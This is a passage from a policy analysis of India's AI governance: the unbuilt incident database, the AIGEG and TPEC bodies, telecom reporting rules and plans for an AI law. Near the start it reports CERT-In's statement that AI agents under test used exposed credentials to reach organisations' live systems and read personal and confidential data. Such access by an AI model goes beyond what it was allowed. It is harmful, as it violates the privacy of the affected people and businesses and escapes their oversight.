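No national AI incident database appears to have been operating by early December 2026. The 2025 Guidelines listed the groundwork as a short-term task and the launch as a medium-term one, but gave no dates for either.

In the meantime, CERT-In has received some of the reports that such a database would collect. On 15 October 2026 it said that AI agents from more than one developer had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during testing and read personal data and confidential business records. CERT-In had received "multiple voluntary disclosures from AI model providers", according to Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026), which drew on TechCrunch and The Hindu. The agents used credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed. CERT-In did not name the developers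 or the organisations.

None of the affected organisations had detected the access. Every case came to light only when a developer disclosed it after an internal review, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny, The Hindu also partly credited CERT-In's own search for such behaviour.

The episode supports the subcommittee's belief that companies will sometimes report their own failures voluntarily. It also shows the weakness of relying first on the organisations that deploy AI, because these victims did not know anything had happened and could not have reported it. A working database would need developers, including foreign ones, to report from the start.

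CERT-In looks like a good host for reports of AI security incidents. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, advised governments to start with these incidents, and CERT-In already has a channel for them. It would be a less obvious place to report a biased pension system, and its staff would need help from people who know how to test for discrimination.

Telecom may be the first sector with compulsory reporting. In October 2026 the telecom regulator, TRAI, proposed requiring phone companies to report serious AI failures to it and take responsibility for any AI they use, including systems bought from vendors, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). If TRAI adopts the rule and uses TEC's format, its records could become one of the local databases in the federated design. But the companies would be reporting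 their failures to the body that holds them responsible, which the subcommittee had hoped to avoid.

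## The bodies India set up instead

The government never created the Technical Secretariat, so the incident database lost its intended operator. The plan was apparently still under consideration in September 2025, when people familiar with it told The Economic Times that the coming AI framework might include a "technical secretariat", according to Telecom Live's *Govt's AI framework may favour tech secretariat over a regulator*. A secretariat would have disappointed the telecom regulator, the Prime Minister's economic advisory council and NITI Aayog, which had all pushed for a statutory authority.

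According to Board Stewardship's summary of the same report, the office would write standards for data security, environmental impact and the labelling of AI-generated media. The subcommittee's six recommendations do not include environmental impact, so the plan seems to have developed further.

On 18 September Vaishnaw promised the framework within ten days and said it would not be "prescriptive", according to Rediff's *India AI Governance Framework by Sept 28* (2025). MeitY released it on 5 November, more than five weeks late. LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) calls it "a significantly changed revision" of the January draft.

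The 2025 Guidelines kept the coordinating committee but renamed it the AI Governance Group (AIGG), suggested the PSA as its chair, and dropped the Technical Secretariat. The only secretariat in the Guidelines is one the drafting committee wanted for the AI Safety Institute (AISI), India's body for AI safety research and testing, to help with "research, drafting, and capacity building". The drafting committee gave no reason for the change.

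The AISI may be the reason. The committee called it "recently established" and gave it several of the secretariat's proposed jobs, such as drafting standards and analysing regulatory gaps. A second technical office in the same ministry might have looked wasteful. But the secretariat would also have borrowed officers from the regulators, which the committee did not suggest for the AISI.

### The AI Governance and Economic Group

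The drafting committee wanted the AIGG to be small, although its illustrative list of members named fourteen institutions. Half were regulators or similar bodies, including the RBI, SEBI and the Competition Commission.

MeitY constituted a different group on 13 April 2026. Under MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), its ten members are:

- the Minister for Electronics and IT (chair)
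- the Minister of State for Electronics and IT (vice-chair)
- the PSA
- the Chief Economic Adviser
- the chief executive of NITI Aayog
- the secretaries, or top civil servants, of the departments of Telecommunications, Economic Affairs, and Science and Technology
- a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat
- the secretary of MeitY (convener)

The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has taken the chair intended for the PSA, who is now an ordinary member. A cabinet minister brings more political weight. But three of the ten members now come from MeitY, which promotes AI, and Vaishnaw, unlike the PSA, has a ministry's programmes to defend.

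No sectoral regulator has a seat. Nadkarni called this a "notable gap", and it is awkward because the group's first task is to coordinate policy across ministries, departments and "sectoral regulators". The finance ministry's seat went to the Department of Economic Affairs rather than the Department of Financial Services, which deals with banks and insurers. Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology gave Financial Services its own heading in the AI report it presented two weeks before MeitY's order. The report also covered home affairs, defence, power and agriculture, which have no seat either.

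India's finance minister already chairs the Financial Stability and Development Council, whose members include the heads of the RBI, SEBI and the insurance regulator. MeitY could have copied that arrangement. The case for leaving the regulators out is that ten people can reach decisions more easily than twenty, and a regulator may not want to appear to take orders from a minister.

### Jobs and the "Economic" in the name

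The AIGEG has nine terms of reference. Six follow the drafting committee's suggestions for the AIGG almost word for word, including studying emerging risks, finding regulatory gaps and making sure that firms comply with local laws. The other three concern the economy:

1. With industry and others, the group should prepare a roadmap for AI deployment over the next decade, covering which jobs AI will affect, where in the country, and how far it will replace workers or assist them.
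2. It should sort AI uses into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer".
3. It should assess the effects on the labour market in advance and plan for the transition, taking account of informal work, differences in skill and regional variation.

These tasks seem to come from the government's annual Economic Survey, published in January 2026. It called for a coordinating authority to balance rapid AI adoption against jobs and social stability, according to KNN India.

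The sorting exercise is the most unusual of the three. The group is to judge each use by whether the country has the data, skills, legal frameworks and capacity for "labour adjustment" to be ready for it. It might classify an AI tool that helps rural nurses read X-rays as "pilot" if good Indian images are scarce. It might classify software that replaces thousands of data-entry clerks in one city as "defer" until the clerks have other work.

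This differs from the risk levels that several respondents to the consultation wanted. The listed criteria do not include harm to the people a system judges, except where the legal frameworks cover it. A credit model could score well on data, skills and jobs and still treat migrant workers unfairly. The order also leaves open what happens if a ministry goes ahead with a use the group has marked "defer".

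The economic tasks may get attention first. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reports that officials expected the AIGEG to steer most funding towards a few uses of AI in healthcare, agriculture and education, with measurable results within 12 to 18 months. Officials also planned consultations to identify which jobs were at risk. The Chief Economic Adviser can help with that work, but the labour ministry has no seat on the AIGEG.

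### The expert committee

On the same day, MeitY set up the Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) to advise the group. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) names the ministry's secretary as chair and five other members: Balaraman Ravindran, who led both earlier panels; Rajat Moona, director of IIT Gandhinagar; and one representative each from Nasscom, DSCI and MAIT, the hardware manufacturers' association.

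The TPEC provides expertise to the group, briefs it on matters of national importance, reports on new AI capabilities, identifies risks and regulatory gaps, follows developments abroad, and contributes to India's diplomacy on AI.

The drafting committee had wanted experts in law, public administration and national security as well as engineering. MeitY's secretary covers public administration, and the two professors are technologists. Industry holds the other three seats, and civil society has none. CIS had asked for a cap on industry's share of the secretariat's staff, and half would be a high cap.

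MeitY's secretary chairs the committee that gives the advice and also convenes the group that receives it. This revives the critics' worry about the secretariat's independence. The secretariat's terms of reference could at least have given it direct access to a committee under the PSA.

Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework* (2026) noted in April that MeitY had not yet announced the TPEC's first meetings or its priorities. Neither body appears to have published minutes or decisions since. This is weak evidence that they are inactive, because government committees can meet without announcing it.

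### Where the secretariat's work went

Some of the secretariat's functions passed to the new bodies or to the AISI. Others have no clear holder:

| Function | Who holds it now | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advise the coordinating body | TPEC | MeitY's TPEC order |
| Map who builds, supplies and uses AI systems | **No clear holder** | The 2025 Guidelines recommend more transparency about these roles but assign the mapping to nobody |
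| Assess risks that cross sectors | AIGEG and TPEC, with analysis from the AISI | Both April orders; 2025 Guidelines |
| Find regulatory gaps | AIGEG and TPEC, with analysis from the AISI | Both April orders; 2025 Guidelines |
| Develop metrics, tests and draft standards | AISI, alongside the standards bodies | 2025 Guidelines |
| Run the AI incident database | **No clear holder** | No operator in the 2025 Guidelines or either April order |
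| Obtain voluntary commitments from industry | **No clear holder** | The AISI is to give practical advice on voluntary measures, but nobody has the job of negotiating them |
| Examine technological measures such as watermarks | AISI for tools; unclear for policy | The 2025 Guidelines give the policy review to the AIGG and TPEC, but neither April order mentions it |

No body is clearly responsible for the three functions that would have produced information: a map of AI systems, a record of failures, and companies' own disclosures. The AIGEG and TPEC need this information to do their job of studying risks and gaps.

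The AISI could probably test the credit model sold to both a bank and an insurer if a regulator asked. But neither the banking nor the insurance regulator sits on the AIGEG, and nobody keeps the map that would show that the two firms share a supplier. The secretariat would have been responsible for finding that link, though it might have missed it too.

The secretariat would also have had staff, which neither April order provides for. Most of the TPEC's members have other full-time jobs. A professor and the director of an institute can give good advice at a meeting but are unlikely to spend a month comparing loan decisions.

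That leaves the AISI as the most likely place for full-time technical staff. The drafting committee asked for it to have adequate resources and suggested a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which a central office works with other institutions. According to Nadkarni, the government told Parliament in July 2026 that it was supporting thirteen Responsible AI projects, in areas such as bias, explainability, deepfake detection and risk assessment. Nadkarni's summary gives no staff numbers for the institute. The projects could produce useful tools, but they would not give the RBI an official to call about a particular model.

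### Can a committee without powers govern AI?

The harshest criticism of the AIGEG came from a retired civil servant in ThePrint's *India's AI group is a coordination committee* (2026), who argued that the group cannot compel a ministry to restructure its training programmes, override a purchase that locks in automation that eliminates jobs, or set binding deadlines. Without such powers, the civil servant wrote, coordination produces reports rather than results. The civil servant proposed a Supreme AI Council under the Prime Minister to set strategy and settle disputes between ministries, with an enlarged AIGEG to carry out its decisions.

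The writer is right about the group's powers, and MeitY does not claim otherwise. An official said of both new bodies that "their role is only to advise the government" and that their recommendations would not be legally binding, according to Infinity Compliance's *Govt keeps options open for future AI legislation*, a repost of a Hindustan Times report. The drafting committee's plan gave the AIGG a stronger role, calling it a "decision-making body".

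Other parts of the criticism are weaker. The article described the convener as a joint-secretary-level official, but the order gives that role to MeitY's secretary, who is far more senior. The article also objected that industry and academia were not permanent members. They do have places on the TPEC, a standing committee, although it only advises the AIGEG.

The government's defence rests on existing laws. According to The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025), Krishnan said in December 2025 that India is "a country with many laws". To avoid hindering innovation, he preferred not to add new ones unless "absolutely necessary". On this view, the AIGEG does not need its own powers, because the RBI can already penalise a bank and the data protection law already covers the misuse of personal data. An advisory group is also quick to create and easy to change.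 MeitY set this one up about five months after the 2025 Guidelines, without waiting for Parliament.

This is a good argument against giving the AIGEG the power to punish companies, but it does little to justify leaving regulators out of the group. If regulators are to enforce the rules, they need to hear what other regulators have found.

A council under the Prime Minister would help most when ministries disagree. The secretaries on the AIGEG answer to different ministers, so a dispute between Telecommunications and Economic Affairs, for example, might have to go to the Cabinet anyway. But the council would have the same trouble as the AIGEG in learning about faults that no regulator has linked together. Adding the regulators to the AIGEG and lending it some technical staff would help more with that problem, and MeitY could probably arrange both with another order.

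### Towards an AI law

The official who described the two bodies as advisory also said that dedicated legislation was unnecessary for now, because AI in India was still in an early, innovation-driven phase. But by the end of April, other officials told Aryan they expected the AIGEG to push for a "unified legal framework" for AI companies, including developers of language models and chatbots. The framework would apply to every company offering AI services in India, set boundaries for their products, and create regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under supervision.

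In June Vaishnaw said that the existing information technology law predated the rapid rise of AI and that India might need a new legal framework, according to The Pioneer. Days after first saying that a separate law might be due, Krishnan announced on 9 July that the government would begin consulting stakeholders and drafting AI regulation, Nadkarni reported.

Vaishnaw said the paper he promised on 8 October "will form the basis for the regulations on AI" (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). Its topics would include safety and security, reskilling, inclusion and limiting harm. He still maintained that a law alone could not regulate AI and wanted a "techno-legal approach", which builds legal requirements into the technology. For example, a lending system might process an applicant's data only if there is a digital record of consent.

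On 23 October he said that AI's risks now warranted a law and more regulation, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). He did not set out draft obligations or say why the government had changed its position. CERT-In's announcement about stray AI agents eight days earlier may have strengthened the case, but the shift had begun months before.

The AIGEG's role in this is unclear. Its tasks include studying the need for legal amendments, and in April officials expected it to lead the push for a legal framework. Since then the announcements have come from Vaishnaw and Krishnan, who chair and convene the group but also run MeitY. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other ministries have shaped the proposals or will see them only when MeitY has finished.

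It is also unclear who would enforce a new law. The law could leave enforcement to the existing regulators, or create the statutory authority that NITI Aayog and the telecom regulator once wanted. The consultation paper, which Hindustan Times reported as delayed amid global concern about AI and encryption, may give the first indication.
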